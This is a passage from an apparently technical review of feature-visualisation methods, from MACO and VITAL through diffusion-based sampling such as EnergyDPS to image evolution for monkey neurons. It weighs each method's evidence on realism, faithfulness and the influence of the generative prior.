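The 2017 recipe works less well on newer networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used it to make images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes from a vision transformer. On average, fine waves were far stronger in these images than in photographs. Fel and colleagues didn't see this excess in older networks such as VGG, and adding more transformations didn't solve it. They argue that scaling up the broad waves no longer holds back the fine ones when a network is very deep.

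Their own method, MACO, doesn't let the loop change the strength of any wave. It writes the image as

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}),$$

where $r$ is the list of magnitudes, averaged over a set of photographs such as ImageNet, and $\varphi$ is the list of phases. The loop adjusts only $\varphi$. This halves the number of values to optimise and removes the need to choose $\lambda$. Fel and colleagues justify it with experiments on human vision, which found that people recognise objects mainly from phase. They needed only two transformations, random crops averaging about a quarter of the image and added noise.

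In one test, six classifiers labelled images made for 500 classes from each of three other networks. Depending on the pair of networks, the classifiers gave the intended label to between 48% and 97% of MACO's images, compared with 20% to 64% for the 2017 method. In another test, with 174 people, MACO's images helped them predict which of two partly covered photographs would activate a class score more. The older images gave no significant benefit over seeing no image.

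Making the images more realistic lowers the activation they produce. On one transformer, MACO's images reached an average class score of about 5. Without the random crops the score rose to 8.2, and without the added noise as well it rose to 11.7, but the images looked less like photographs of the class. The most plausible image differs from the most activating one, so each method is a compromise between them.

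Fixing the magnitudes also restricts what MACO can show, because every image must contain the same mix of coarse and fine detail as an average photograph. MACO therefore can't properly reproduce a clear sky, which has much less fine detail, or a wire fence, which has an unusual amount at one particular spacing. Images must include detail even where the unit doesn't need it, so MACO records which pixels had the largest gradients during the run and makes the rest transparent. More fundamentally, Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an image may have to look unnatural to expose something odd that a network has learned.

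### VITAL: matching real photographs

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) largely replace maximisation with matching to reference images. They run the references through the network, then optimise an image until its activations in several layers have a similar distribution to those of the references. For a class, the references are random photographs of that class. For a unit inside the network, they are the image patches that activate it most.

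VITAL compares two distributions by sorting both sets of activations and averaging the squared differences between the smallest values, the next smallest, and so on. Suppose a channel has activations of 0, 0, 1 and 9 at four positions in a photograph. An image with one strong match has the values 9, 0, 1 and 0. The sorted lists are identical, so the loss is zero even though the match is in a different place. An image that repeats the pattern everywhere might have 8, 9, 9 and 9. Its loss is (64 + 81 + 64 + 0)/4, or about 52. Ordinary activation maximisation would score the second image higher, which is one reason its results are so repetitive.

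Matching every activation would also copy things that merely accompany what the unit responds to. VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the unit. In one example, a unit responds to ears, and a channel in an earlier layer is active on the background. The estimate gives the background almost no weight, so little of it appears in the image.

Görgün and colleagues asked CLIP to name the class shown in each image. The table shows how often its first answer was right.

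| Network | 2017 method | MACO | VITAL | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7% | 13% | 67% | 69% |
| ConvNeXt | 3% | 7% | 64% | 66% |
| DenseNet-121 | 5% | 9% | 59% | 71% |
| ViT-L-16 | 2% | 4% | 68% | 65% |
| ViT-L-32 | 10% | 18% | 56% | 66% |

A study with 58 participants supported the CLIP results. Participants gave VITAL's images higher ratings for how well they matched a class name or a unit's top-activating patches. When participants described class images in their own words, their descriptions of VITAL's images were also closer to the true class.

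MACO did much worse in this test than in those by its developers, Fel and colleagues. ResNet-50 itself recognised only 29% of the MACO images that Görgün and colleagues made from it, whereas Fel and colleagues found that other classifiers recognised at least 82% of the MACO images made from a similar network. The two studies used different networks and settings, so both results could be right, but Görgün and colleagues' comparison deserves some caution because they developed a competing method.

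CLIP's answers measure whether an image is recognisable, but they don't show that it is faithful. VITAL copies statistics from photographs of a class, so its images can be expected to look like that class. If a network identified huskies by the snow around them, a faithful image for "husky" might be mostly snow, and CLIP would not classify it as a husky. VITAL might well show the snow too, but only if the reference photographs contain it and the estimate of relevance picks it up. For an inner unit, the references are top-activating images, so VITAL also has the limits of a dataset search.

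### Feature accentuation: starting from a photograph

All these methods give a general picture of a unit and don't explain why it was active on one particular photograph. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts the loop from that photograph, $x_0$, and exaggerates whatever activates the unit. Leaving out the random transformations, it maximises

$$s(x) - \lambda \, \lVert f_\ell(x) - f_\ell(x_0) \rVert,$$

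where $f_\ell(x)$ is the list of activations in layer $\ell$. The second term keeps the network's early processing of the new image close to its processing of the original.

The penalty works best when it compares activations in an early layer. The suggested reason is that early layers contain edge detectors, which greatly amplify small differences between pixels, so faint noise incurs a large penalty and the loop has to strengthen details that are already there. If the penalty compares pixels instead, the loop spreads faint patterns over the whole picture, as in the linear example. If it compares activations in a late layer, new objects appear all over the picture.

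Exaggerating a mistaken label in a photograph is useful for explaining the network's mistake. One network labelled a barber's shop as a truck, and exaggerating "truck" turned a wrinkled curtain into the side of a truck. A photograph of archery got the label "chainsaw", and when that label was exaggerated, the orange-tipped arrows became the handle and their grey shafts became the blade.

The method can also produce a false explanation. When the researchers exaggerated "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana, parts of a school bus appeared, although the iguana had strongly suppressed that class score. Conversely, a photograph that already matches the unit perfectly has no room to change. The amount of change is therefore a poor guide to whether the feature was there to begin with. The proposed fix is to show the changes only where a heatmap indicates that the original photograph activated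 the unit, using the same brightness scale for all images, which makes the result only as reliable as the heatmap.

### What works on vision transformers

Each block of a vision transformer has two main parts. In the attention part, patches exchange information using three lists of numbers, called queries, keys and values. The feed-forward part then processes each patch separately. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) tried to optimise images for both parts. The images for queries, keys and values were mostly high-frequency noise, while those for feed-forward units were recognisable pictures.

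The score was the sum of a unit's activations over all patches. The method combined a total variation penalty with random shifts, random colour changes and added noise, and it worked on 38 models. One optimised image looked like gravel. The photograph that most activated the same unit showed a lizard on a gravel road, and the unit was active on the gravel but not on the lizard.

Ghiasi and colleagues think that size explains the difference. In the model they studied most, each patch has 3,072 feed-forward units but only 768 numbers elsewhere, so each of those numbers may have to represent several concepts. This fits the superposition hypothesis, but the experiment can't distinguish this explanation from another. The feed-forward part applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately, which may lead training to give individual units their own meanings.

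*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) optimised images in frequency space, with random transformations, for three convolutional networks and one vision transformer. All four networks produced recognisable ladybirds, monarch butterflies and pineapples, but the transformer's were more diffuse. Zhu and Cangelosi attribute this to how attention combines information from the whole image. That may be partly right, but much of the diffuseness probably comes from the optimisation method, since Fel and colleagues had already found that this kind of optimisation adds too much fine detail on transformers, and a different method, VITAL, gets clear objects from them.

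### Features inside a diffusion model

An SAE feature is as easy to target as a neuron, because the SAE's calculations are differentiable too. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) optimised an image to activate a feature in a small classifier. Circles emerged from the noise and then took on the dimpled texture of a golf ball.

Models that produce images are harder to study this way. A diffusion model starts from noise and removes a little at a time, and the same feature may do different things early and late in the process. Many diffusion models also work on a latent, a compressed version of the image that a decoder turns into pixels. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) studies one such model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, by adapting activation maximisation to find inputs that activate SAE features in one of its layers.

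They first found the stages at which each feature was active most often, then optimised a separate latent for each stage. The model was trained with a certain amount of noise at each stage, so they tried adding that amount before every step, which improved the results for some features and worsened them for others. The decoder was trained on latents with values mostly between −3 and 3 and produces garish colours outside that range, so they also penalised values beyond it.

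When they started from random noise, every feature they tested produced only more noise. They therefore started from an image that the model had generated while they amplified the feature. This creates a risk that the final picture shows what the feature causes the model to draw rather than what activates it.

The starting images for feature 9984 showed no consistent diagonal structure, but the optimised ones always had strokes running from top left to bottom right, so the diagonal probably did not come from the starting images. The photographs and paintings that activated the feature had no object or texture in common. They all contained the diagonal, but it would be hard to spot without knowing to look for it. The optimised image reached an activation of 10.6, compared with 3 to 4 in normal use. Testing images with the opposite diagonal would be a good way to check the interpretation that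 the feature responds to diagonal composition.

Individual channels in the same layer gave much worse results. One produced a jumble of eyes, noses, paws and feathers. The settings also mattered. The image for another SAE feature looked like a muddy crowd, but with stronger random transformations it showed cables, which also appeared in the feature's top-activating images. Szokalski and Modrzejewski judged the results by eye and studied only one layer of one model, so it's too early to say how often the method works.

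### Text

With text, the loop can't make small changes, because there is nothing halfway between two words. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, use the gradient only to suggest replacements for each token (a word or part of a word), then run the model on the candidates and keep the best. Their version of $R$ measures how improbable the text is according to a language model, and they run eight values of $\lambda$ side by side, so the user can choose between fluent text and high activation. One neuron in the language model Pythia-12B responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". Optimisation showed that two such phrases together activate it even more strongly, and that it also responds strongly to the misspelling "exmaple", which a search would need a large dataset to find. At a typical level of fluency, the optimised text produced activations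 1 to 1.5 units higher than the best passages from 500 million tokens, on a neuron whose highest recorded activation was about 10. For random directions, however, a search did slightly better when the text had to be fluent. Results also varied widely between runs, with the highest activation ranging from 2.4 to 10.2 over 60 runs on the same neuron.

### What optimisation offers that a search does not

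With the simpler priors, activation maximisation can work without a dataset. This matters when, for example, a hospital can share a trained network but not its patients' scans. MACO needs the average Fourier magnitudes of a set of photographs, which anyone can calculate once and reuse. VITAL needs the photographs themselves.

Zhou and colleagues add that optimisation takes less computation than a search, which is true for a handful of units but not for all of them. A search runs the network once on each image and can record every unit at the same time, while optimisation starts again for each unit. At the rate of about 25 seconds per image that Görgün and colleagues measured for MACO, optimising one image for each feature of an SAE with 100,000 features would take 29 days on one machine.

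The loop can also reach inputs that no dataset contains. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) optimised an input for the face area in a model that predicts brain activity, and the result activated that area about four times as strongly as a portrait photograph. The comparison used only one portrait, so the gap between this input and the best photograph may be smaller. Still, a search through photographs might never reveal that the modelled area can respond so much more strongly than it did to a real face. The high activation does not mean that the model treats the input as a face in any ordinary sense.

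Reversing the sign of $s$ makes the loop minimise the unit's activation. A search can also rank the least activating photographs, but optimisation isn't limited to images in the dataset, and it can raise one unit while holding another down. *Structured Visual Landscape* (2026) cites work using generative models to suppress responses or change them selectively, in both brains and artificial networks. As in a search, the researcher has to use a channel's totals from before the network replaces negative ones with zero. Small changes to the image don't affect an activation stuck at zero, so the gradient would give the loop no direction.

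## How generative models make images for a unit

Hand-designed priors cover only a few properties of pictures. A smoothness penalty, for example, discourages static but not a grey blob. A generative model is a much more detailed image prior because it has learned from a large collection of photographs how to produce new images like them. However, using one makes it harder to tell which details come from the unit rather than from the model.

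A *generator network* turns a list of numbers, its input code, into an image in one pass. Researchers often train it alongside a second network, the discriminator. The discriminator learns to distinguish the generator's images from photographs, while the generator learns to make images that the discriminator misclassifies. Together, the two networks form a generative adversarial network, or GAN. Diffusion models make an image by removing noise step by step. They often also take a text prompt, which an encoder converts into numbers that influence every step.

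### Searching a generator's input code

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, kept the loop of activation maximisation but used it to adjust the input code instead of the pixels:

$$h_{t+1} = h_t + \epsilon \, \frac{\partial}{\partial h_t} \Big[ a(G(h_t)) - \lambda \lVert h_t \rVert \Big]$$

Here $h$ is the code, $G(h)$ is the image the generator makes from it, and $a$ is the unit's activation. At each step the generator makes an image, the network under study calculates the activation, and the gradient runs back through both networks to update the code, while their weights stay fixed. The code has 4,096 numbers, and changing any one of them changes many pixels together, so the optimisation can't easily build up faint noise one pixel at a time.

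Dosovitskiy and Brox had trained the generator in earlier work to reconstruct photographs from their activations in CaffeNet, an eight-layer ImageNet classifier. Each photograph's code consisted of the 4,096 activations in CaffeNet's sixth layer. Training rewarded the generator for matching the photograph's pixels and CaffeNet activations, and for producing an image that the discriminator classified as real. Many codes don't correspond to any photograph, so Nguyen and colleagues penalised large codes and kept each number within three standard deviations of zero, as measured across real photographs.

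The images depended on which CaffeNet layer the generator inverted. Generators for the earlier, convolutional layers tended to produce repeated fragments. The suggested reason is that each number in such a code controls only a small patch, so nothing controls how many robins, for example, appear in the whole picture. In the sixth layer, by contrast, each number depends on the whole image.

To test whether the images' realism comes from the generator, the researchers trained three new networks of CaffeNet's design, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 classes of altered pictures. One network's altered pictures had their quarters shuffled, another's had their colour channels swapped, and the third's were blurry. Although the generator was the same as before, it produced jumbled objects, wrong colours and washed-out detail for the altered classes, while its images for the ordinary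 classes often looked normal.

The training data also seemed to explain why images for "school bus" often showed a bus off to one side. Only 2% of the training photographs for that class showed a bus in a standard view, compared with 31% for table lamps. The researchers moved the standard views of five such classes into new classes and trained a network on the relabelled photographs. Its images for the new school bus class showed whole buses with wheels and windows.

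These experiments are good evidence that the generator can depict strange things when a unit responds to them, but not that it leaves out ordinary things the unit ignores. The paper argues that if an image made for "lawn mower" contains grass, we can be more confident that the unit has learned to respond to grass. But the generator learned from photographs, including some of lawn mowers on grass, so a code that produces a mower may well produce grass too. Covering the grass and measuring the activation again would test more directly whether the unit responds to it.

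The generator worked well for a network of nearly the same design trained to recognise scenes. Image quality was lower for GoogLeNet and lower still for ResNet-50, and faces came out badly even for units in CaffeNet. Nguyen and colleagues therefore warn in their 2019 survey against comparing networks by their images, because the generator may suit one network better than another. A clear image also doesn't indicate a high activation, since the 2016 experiments found no correlation between the two.

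### Searching for a prompt

With a diffusion model, a researcher can search for a prompt instead. DiffExplainer adjusts the numbers that represent the prompt until the resulting images activate the unit strongly. These numbers don't have to correspond to any words, so a person can't read the prompt. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) restricted the search to real words.

DEXTER starts with a sentence with gaps and uses the language model BERT to fill them. BERT would normally choose the most likely words, so to steer it, DEXTER puts a list of adjustable numbers in front of the sentence. The search changes only these numbers. DEXTER uses the Gumbel-softmax, a standard approximation, to pass a gradient through the choice of a word while still picking a single word. A lookup table then translates the word into the vocabulary of CLIP, whose text encoder supplies the prompt to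 Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion makes an image, the network under study calculates the activation, and the gradient runs back to the adjustable numbers.

By then the gradient is often too weak to be useful. DEXTER therefore records which word has given the best average result in each gap and also trains the numbers to make BERT choose that word again. This shorter route gives the search a stronger signal, and averaging keeps the search from settling on a bad word because of one lucky image.

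The prompt is now a description that people can read, but words express some features better than others. Carnemolla and colleagues showed 100 online participants images from both methods next to photographs with heatmaps of where a unit was active. Participants favoured DEXTER for similarity in meaning and context, and DiffExplainer for similarity in shape, texture and colour. A possible reason is that the unrestricted numbers can express visual details that a few words can't, but the two methods also differ in other ways.

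### Searching the whole diffusion process

*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) adjusts both the starting noise and the text inputs of Stable Diffusion. The version it uses adds no noise after the start, so these completely determine the final image. At each step, the model uses one text input for the prompt and one for an empty prompt, and it exaggerates the difference between their effects. *DiG-IN* adjusts both text inputs separately for every step, which gives it far more freedom than a single prompt would.

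Each update takes a lot of computation because DiG-IN has to run the whole diffusion process, calculate the unit's activation on the finished image, and then follow the gradient back through every denoising step. Keeping all the intermediate results would take too much memory, so DiG-IN recalculates them as needed.

To choose a starting point for its search, DiG-IN uses a vision-language model to list the objects in the training images that activate the unit most. Stable Diffusion then makes pictures of each object, and the search starts from the object whose pictures give the highest average activation. If the top training images all show only one facet of the unit, the search will start from that facet too and may never leave it.

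DiG-IN can distinguish units that respond to similar things. Four units in the last layer of one ImageNet classifier all responded to some kind of water. Augustin and colleagues generated images for each unit that strongly activated it but not the other three. Someone who only looked at photographs might have labelled all four "water". The method can also edit a real photograph to raise or lower a unit's activation while keeping the main object almost unchanged, which makes it useful for investigating biases.

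### Tilting the distribution of photographs

Dataset search, pixel optimisation and generative models all find images with high activations, but not the same ones. Zhou and colleagues compare the methods by treating each as a way of drawing images from a probability distribution. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of an image among natural images, and $q(x)$ its probability among the images that a method produces. They argue that $q$ should have a high average activation but otherwise stay as close to $p$ as possible. Their measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

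$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_x q(x) \log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as $q$ puts more weight on images that are rare under $p$. Now fix the average activation $s(x)$ at some level and look for the $q$ with the lowest divergence. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\log q(x) = \log p(x) + \beta s(x)$ plus a constant, so

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}.$$

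The symbol $\propto$ means that the right-hand side still has to be scaled so that the probabilities add up to one. The number $\beta$ depends on the chosen level of activation. At $\beta = 0$ the formula gives the distribution of natural images, and raising $\beta$ gives more probability to images that activate the unit more strongly.

In this invented example, a unit responds to wheels and there are only four kinds of image. The last three columns give each kind's share of the tilted distribution.

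| Kind of image | Natural share | Activation | β = 1 | β = 1.5 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wheel | 90.1% | 0 | 11% | 0.7% | under 0.01% |
| Wheel on a car | 8% | 4 | 53% | 24% | 0.9% |
| Lone wheel | 1.9% | 5 | 34% | 26% | 1.5% |
| Unnatural wheel pattern | 0.0001% | 12 | 2% | 49% | 98% |

At $\beta = 1$, for instance, a car's wheel gets a weight of $0.08 \times e^4 \approx 4.4$ and a lone wheel gets $0.019 \times e^5 \approx 2.8$. The weights of all four kinds total about 8.25, and dividing each by this total gives the shares in the table.

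A dataset search discards everything below a threshold and keeps the natural proportions above it. In a collection of 10,000 photographs, about 190 show a lone wheel, and there is a 1% chance that any show the unnatural pattern. The top nine will therefore almost certainly all be lone wheels, with no sign that the unit also responds to wheels on cars. If the researcher instead samples from everything above a threshold, raising it from 3.9 to 4.1 removes all the car wheels, which make up 81% of the selection at 3.9.

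Activation maximisation without a prior moves towards the pattern, which has the highest activation. Adding a penalty $R$ changes the target to the peak of $e^{s(x) - \lambda R(x)}$, so $e^{-\lambda R(x)}$ in effect replaces $p(x)$. This is a poor substitute if $R$ measures only smoothness. Even with a perfect prior, the loop would still return only one peak. If each kind in the table were one image, the loop with a perfect prior at $\beta = 1$ would return the car's wheel every time and never the lone wheel.

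The peak of a distribution can also be unlike a typical sample from it. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but that sequence will almost certainly never occur. Zhou and colleagues argue that optimised images have the same problem, because an image has many thousands of pixel values and the most probable combination may be very unusual.

Sampling from the tilted distribution gives a mixture that changes smoothly with $\beta$. Raising $\beta$ from 1 to 1.1 increases the pattern's share from 2% to 4% and hardly affects the rest, but by $\beta = 2$ nearly all the samples are patterns. The choice of $\beta$ therefore matters as much as the choice of a threshold. At $\beta = 1$, a set of nine samples would include about one image with no wheel, which might puzzle a viewer.

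Because of how the problem is set up, the tilted distribution is always at least as close to natural images as a truncated one with the same average activation. In the example, keeping everything above a threshold of 3 gives an average activation of 4.19 and a divergence of 2.31. The tilted distribution reaches the same average at $\beta \approx 1.04$ with a divergence of 2.08. The lower divergence doesn't show that people will learn more from the tilted set. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that realism is different from interpretability, and that a natural-image prior may miss unnatural images that matter to the network.

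The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues had already covered some of this. It describes an update that combines a step towards higher activation, a step towards a more plausible image, and a small amount of random noise. The noise keeps repeated updates from settling on a peak, so they visit different images roughly in proportion to their probability. A generator with this kind of update and a learned prior over its codes gave more varied images than the 2016 method, whose images had tended to resemble the nine photographs that most activated the unit.

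### EnergyDPS and its ratings

To sample from the tilted distribution in practice, Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model in place of $p$ and adjust each denoising step. Their method, EnergyDPS, does the following at every step:

1. The diffusion model estimates the finished image, $\hat{x}_0$, from the current noisy one, $x_i$.
2. The network under study calculates the unit's activation on that estimate.
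3. The gradient shows how changing $x_i$ would change this activation.
4. The diffusion model takes its normal step, including some fresh noise, to reach $x'_{i-1}$.
5. EnergyDPS then nudges the result towards higher activation:

$$x_{i-1} = x'_{i-1} + \zeta_i \, \beta \, \frac{\partial s(\hat{x}_0)}{\partial x_i}$$

Here $\zeta_i$ is the step size. The estimate is necessary because the network under study was trained on clean photographs, so its activation on a half-noisy image would mean little. Zhou and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the method samples from the tilted distribution. In practice it is an approximation, because it uses a single estimate in place of all the finished images that the current noisy image could become.

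EnergyDPS runs the diffusion model only once per image and has no prompt to optimise, whereas DiG-IN repeats the run for every update. EnergyDPS is still slower than optimising pixels and uses more memory, because a run has many steps and each step needs a gradient.

The main test used DINOv3, a recent vision network from Meta. Zhou and colleagues trained an SAE variant on one of its layers and picked 100 random features with high activations. For each feature they made four images each with EnergyDPS, DiffExplainer and MACO, which optimises an image while holding its mix of coarse and fine detail fixed. They tuned all three methods so that the images activated the feature about as strongly as its top four ImageNet photographs did. Four people and two AI models then described what the images in each set had in common and rated how clear the common element was from 1 to 4, without being told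 which method had produced the set.

| Method | Average activation | Human rating | GPT-5.4 rating | Gemini rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnergyDPS | 16.2 | 2.92 | 2.90 | 3.09 |
| MACO | 16.5 | 1.92 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.3 | 1.95 | 2.14 | 1.90 |

A difference of about one point on a four-point scale is large, and people and AI models agreed on which method was best. The raters' descriptions of the EnergyDPS images were also slightly more alike than their descriptions of the other sets. But nobody rated the top-activating photographs, so the test doesn't show that EnergyDPS is better than a simple dataset search.

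The ratings also measure clarity, not faithfulness. SAE features come without correct labels, so there was nothing to check the raters' descriptions against. Matching the activations rules out that EnergyDPS just made attractive pictures that didn't activate the feature. But the diffusion model could still have given all four images in a set something obvious in common that has little to do with why the feature is active. In a better test, people would use the images to predict the feature's activation on new photographs.

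### What the generator adds and leaves out

Samples from the tilted distribution will contain things the unit ignores, because tilting doesn't change the relative probability of two images with the same activation. In the earlier example, 95% of wheel photographs show a road. If the unit responds only to the wheel, 95% of the wheel images in the tilted distribution will also show a road, whatever the value of $\beta$. Sampling therefore has the same problem as a dataset search, even though every image is new, and needs the same masking tests.

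A real generator makes this worse if its distribution differs from that of photographs. In the wheel example, a generator might almost always put wheels on cars, so that car wheels have a share of 9.8% and lone wheels only 0.1%. At $\beta = 1$ the samples would then be 82% car wheels and 2% lone wheels, compared with 53% and 34% before. Anyone looking at the new samples would probably conclude that the unit responds to cars, even though the unit has not changed.

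One of Zhou and colleagues' experiments shows how much such influences can change an image. They steered images towards a feature of DINOv3 and, at the same time, towards a fixed text prompt, using CLIP to score the match with the prompt. As they strengthened the prompt, the CLIP score rose from about 4 to 41 and the images changed a great deal, while the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. They present this as a warning against mixing a class label or prompt into the objective. It also means that a high activation alone is weak evidence of what else will be in the picture.

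A generator also can't produce some images. If it gives the unnatural wheel pattern a probability of zero, the tilted probability is zero too, however strongly the pattern activates the unit. The same applies to anything missing from the generator's training data, such as an unusual type of medical scan. This limitation is reasonable for someone who wants to know what a unit does on ordinary photographs, but it is serious for someone looking for inputs that make the network fail, because the pattern with an activation of 12 may be what they need.

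Changing only the prompt is more restrictive still, because the method can choose only among the distributions that some prompt produces, and the tilted distribution may not be one of them. Zhou and colleagues prove that the best prompt then strays further from natural images than necessary, by at least the divergence between the tilted distribution and the nearest one that a prompt can produce. It is much harder to find a prompt for a curve at one particular angle, or for a polysemantic unit that responds to both cat faces and car fronts, than to find one for "dog". Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is why prompt methods can succeed on class scores but fail on features inside a network.

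### Generators and neurons in monkey cortex

If two generators produce different images for the same unit, at least some of the difference must come from the generators. Researchers have made this comparison with neurons in living monkeys. They can't get a gradient from a brain, so they have to guide the image search by how fast a neuron fires in response to each image.

*Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network* (Ponce, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) used the same generator as Nguyen and colleagues (2016). The researchers began with 40 images of random grey textures and showed each to a monkey for a tenth of a second while recording from a neuron or a small group of neurons. The codes for the ten images that produced the most firing went into the next round unchanged. A genetic algorithm made 30 more codes by combining and randomly altering existing ones, favouring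 those that had produced stronger responses. This continued for up to 250 rounds over one to three hours.

Most of the recordings came from the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. Firing in response to the synthetic images increased significantly in 45 of 46 experiments across six monkeys. In 25 of them, responses to the best synthetic image and the best natural one differed clearly, and the synthetic image produced the stronger response in 24. The natural images numbered a few thousand at most, so others may produce stronger responses. But when Ponce and colleagues ran the same search on units in CaffeNet, the synthetic images often activated the units more strongly than any of more than 1.4 million photographs did.

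The images were fairly consistent. For one neuron, three separate runs each produced a brown object topped by a smaller pink or brown area with dark spots. Among 2,550 natural images, this neuron responded most to the faces and torsos of monkeys. The researchers also ran the search in the primary visual cortex (V1), where many neurons respond to edges at a particular angle that is easy to measure. The average correlation between the angles in the synthetic images and each neuron's measured response to stripes was 0.59, compared with 0.01 when the researchers shuffled the data.

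These results show that the search finds images that strongly activate neurons, but because they use only one generator, they can't show how much of each picture comes from the generator. This generator is unusually flexible. Rose, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, note that codes it wasn't trained on can produce pictures that resemble no particular object. This lets the neuron's responses shape the image more freely, but also makes the results hard to describe.

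Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, compared it with BigGAN, a generator that makes realistic pictures of objects from ImageNet's classes. They ran both searches at the same time for each site, mixing the two sets of images so that changes in the monkey's attention or the recording would affect both equally. The table shows how often each search produced a significant increase in firing in areas from early to late in visual processing.

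| Area | Flexible generator | BigGAN |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior inferotemporal cortex | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

BigGAN's first images activated the V1 neurons more strongly than the flexible generator's did, but the search couldn't improve on them, and the flexible generator soon overtook BigGAN. An experimenter with only BigGAN might have concluded that the neurons had no consistent pattern to find. A failed search can therefore reflect what a generator can vary, and it is weak evidence about the neuron unless another generator fails too.

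The two generators also differ in design, training and code size (4,096 numbers against 256), so the experiment can't isolate the effect of realism. Wang and Ponce point out that if BigGAN were just harder to steer, it should have done worse in every area. But in posterior inferotemporal cortex, the two had almost the same success rate, and where both searches succeeded, they reached nearly the same firing rate. BigGAN took about 18 rounds to do so, compared with 22 for the other generator.

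The images for the same site nevertheless looked very different. For one site, the flexible generator produced a brown curved surface, while BigGAN produced a bird-like animal on grass, with a similar curve at its neck. Someone who saw only the BigGAN image might have concluded that the site responds to birds. In Harvard's *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons 'want'*, Wang says that the label "cat neuron" can be useful for a neuron that responds to a cat, but "can also be a trap".

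Wang and Ponce think most of these sites respond to small local patterns that can appear in many different objects. To test this, they estimated which regions of each image best predicted the firing rate. The resulting maps for the two generators had a median correlation of 0.13 when they came from the same site and about zero when they came from different sites. The images' overall features had a similarity of 0.414 for the same site and 0.397 for different sites. Both differences are statistically significant but small. The results support shared patterns on average, but some sites may still respond to several unrelated things.

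In the posterior inferotemporal cortex, the two generators' images produced equal average responses, but the timing differed. The flexible generator's images produced more firing between 50 and 90 milliseconds after they appeared, and BigGAN's produced more from about 110 milliseconds. Two synthetic images that activate a neuron equally may therefore do so in different ways.

Wang and Ponce ran the same comparison on artificial networks. The flexible generator reached higher activations in every layer they tested, including the final layer, whose units represent object classes. The gap was smaller in the deepest layers, but it never closed, whereas in the monkeys it did. A researcher who used only the photorealistic generator would have underestimated how strongly these networks' units can respond. Wang and Ponce recommend using several generators, so that researchers don't mistake a feature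 that only one generator produces for a property of the neuron.

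## Whether a network processes synthetic images as it does photographs

Two images can produce the same activation in a unit but very different activations in the layers before it. Suppose a class unit for "dog" takes a weighted sum of four earlier channels. The ear, snout and fur channels each have a weight of 1, and a channel for ripples on water has a weight of 0.2. A photograph of a dog might activate the ear, snout and fur channels at 4 each, for a total of 12. An optimised image could leave all three at zero and drive the ripple channel to 100, for a total of 20.

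The optimised image would be accurate in one sense, because the unit does respond to ripples that strong. But if no photograph activates the ripple channel above 5, ripples never add more than 1 to the dog score in normal use, so the image would barely explain why the unit is active on photographs of dogs.

Real networks can behave just as oddly. In *SPOOK*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) started from a blank white image and changed single colour values at random, keeping a change only if it brought the network's output closer to a target. For CLIP, the target was a caption such as "a photo of an Irish water spaniel", so an image's similarity to the caption is in effect the activation of a direction in CLIP's output. After 50,000 attempted changes, the images differed from plain white in only 0.29% of their values on average and looked white with a few coloured dots. CLIP still matched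 94% of them to the intended class, out of 1,000 classes. Their average similarity to the caption was 0.33, compared with 0.27 for real photographs.

The dots might have been a faint version of something that photographs also contain. To check, Gupta and colleagues gradually blended each dotted image into a photograph that matched the target. Partway through the blend, the match often dropped sharply, to below its level for either image alone, which suggests that the network processed the two images differently. This evidence is indirect, because blending also makes the dots fainter and covers them with other detail. A better test would have to examine the layers between the input and the target.

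### Comparing activations layer by layer

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) ran such a test on InceptionV1, using the optimisation method from *Feature Visualization*. They chose class units in the last layer because the training labels specify what those units should respond to. Photographs of cats share features such as paws and whiskers, so they should activate some of the same units in earlier layers. A good optimised image of a cat should activate those units too.

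For each layer, the researchers took the activations that two images produced and calculated Spearman's rank correlation. This ranks the neurons by activation for each image and measures how well the rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to 0 for no relationship. Any two images will agree to some extent, so the researchers needed baselines. They used pairs of photographs from the same class as the upper baseline and pairs from different classes as the lower one, then placed the optimised images on that scale:

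$$\text{score} = \frac{r_{\text{optimised}} - r_{\text{different}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{different}}}$$

Here $r_{\text{optimised}}$ is the average correlation between optimised images and photographs of the same class. If the correlations in some layer were 0.22 for optimised images, 0.20 for different classes and 0.30 for the same class, the score would be 0.2.

Comparing every validation photograph in all 138 layers and sub-layers would have taken about 1,800 years. The researchers therefore picked ten classes at random, made ten optimised images for each, and compared a fraction of the possible pairs. They left out photographs that the network misclassified.

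The score was close to zero through roughly the first two thirds of the network. In those layers, an optimised image for a class resembled photographs of that class about as little as photographs of other classes did. The score rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

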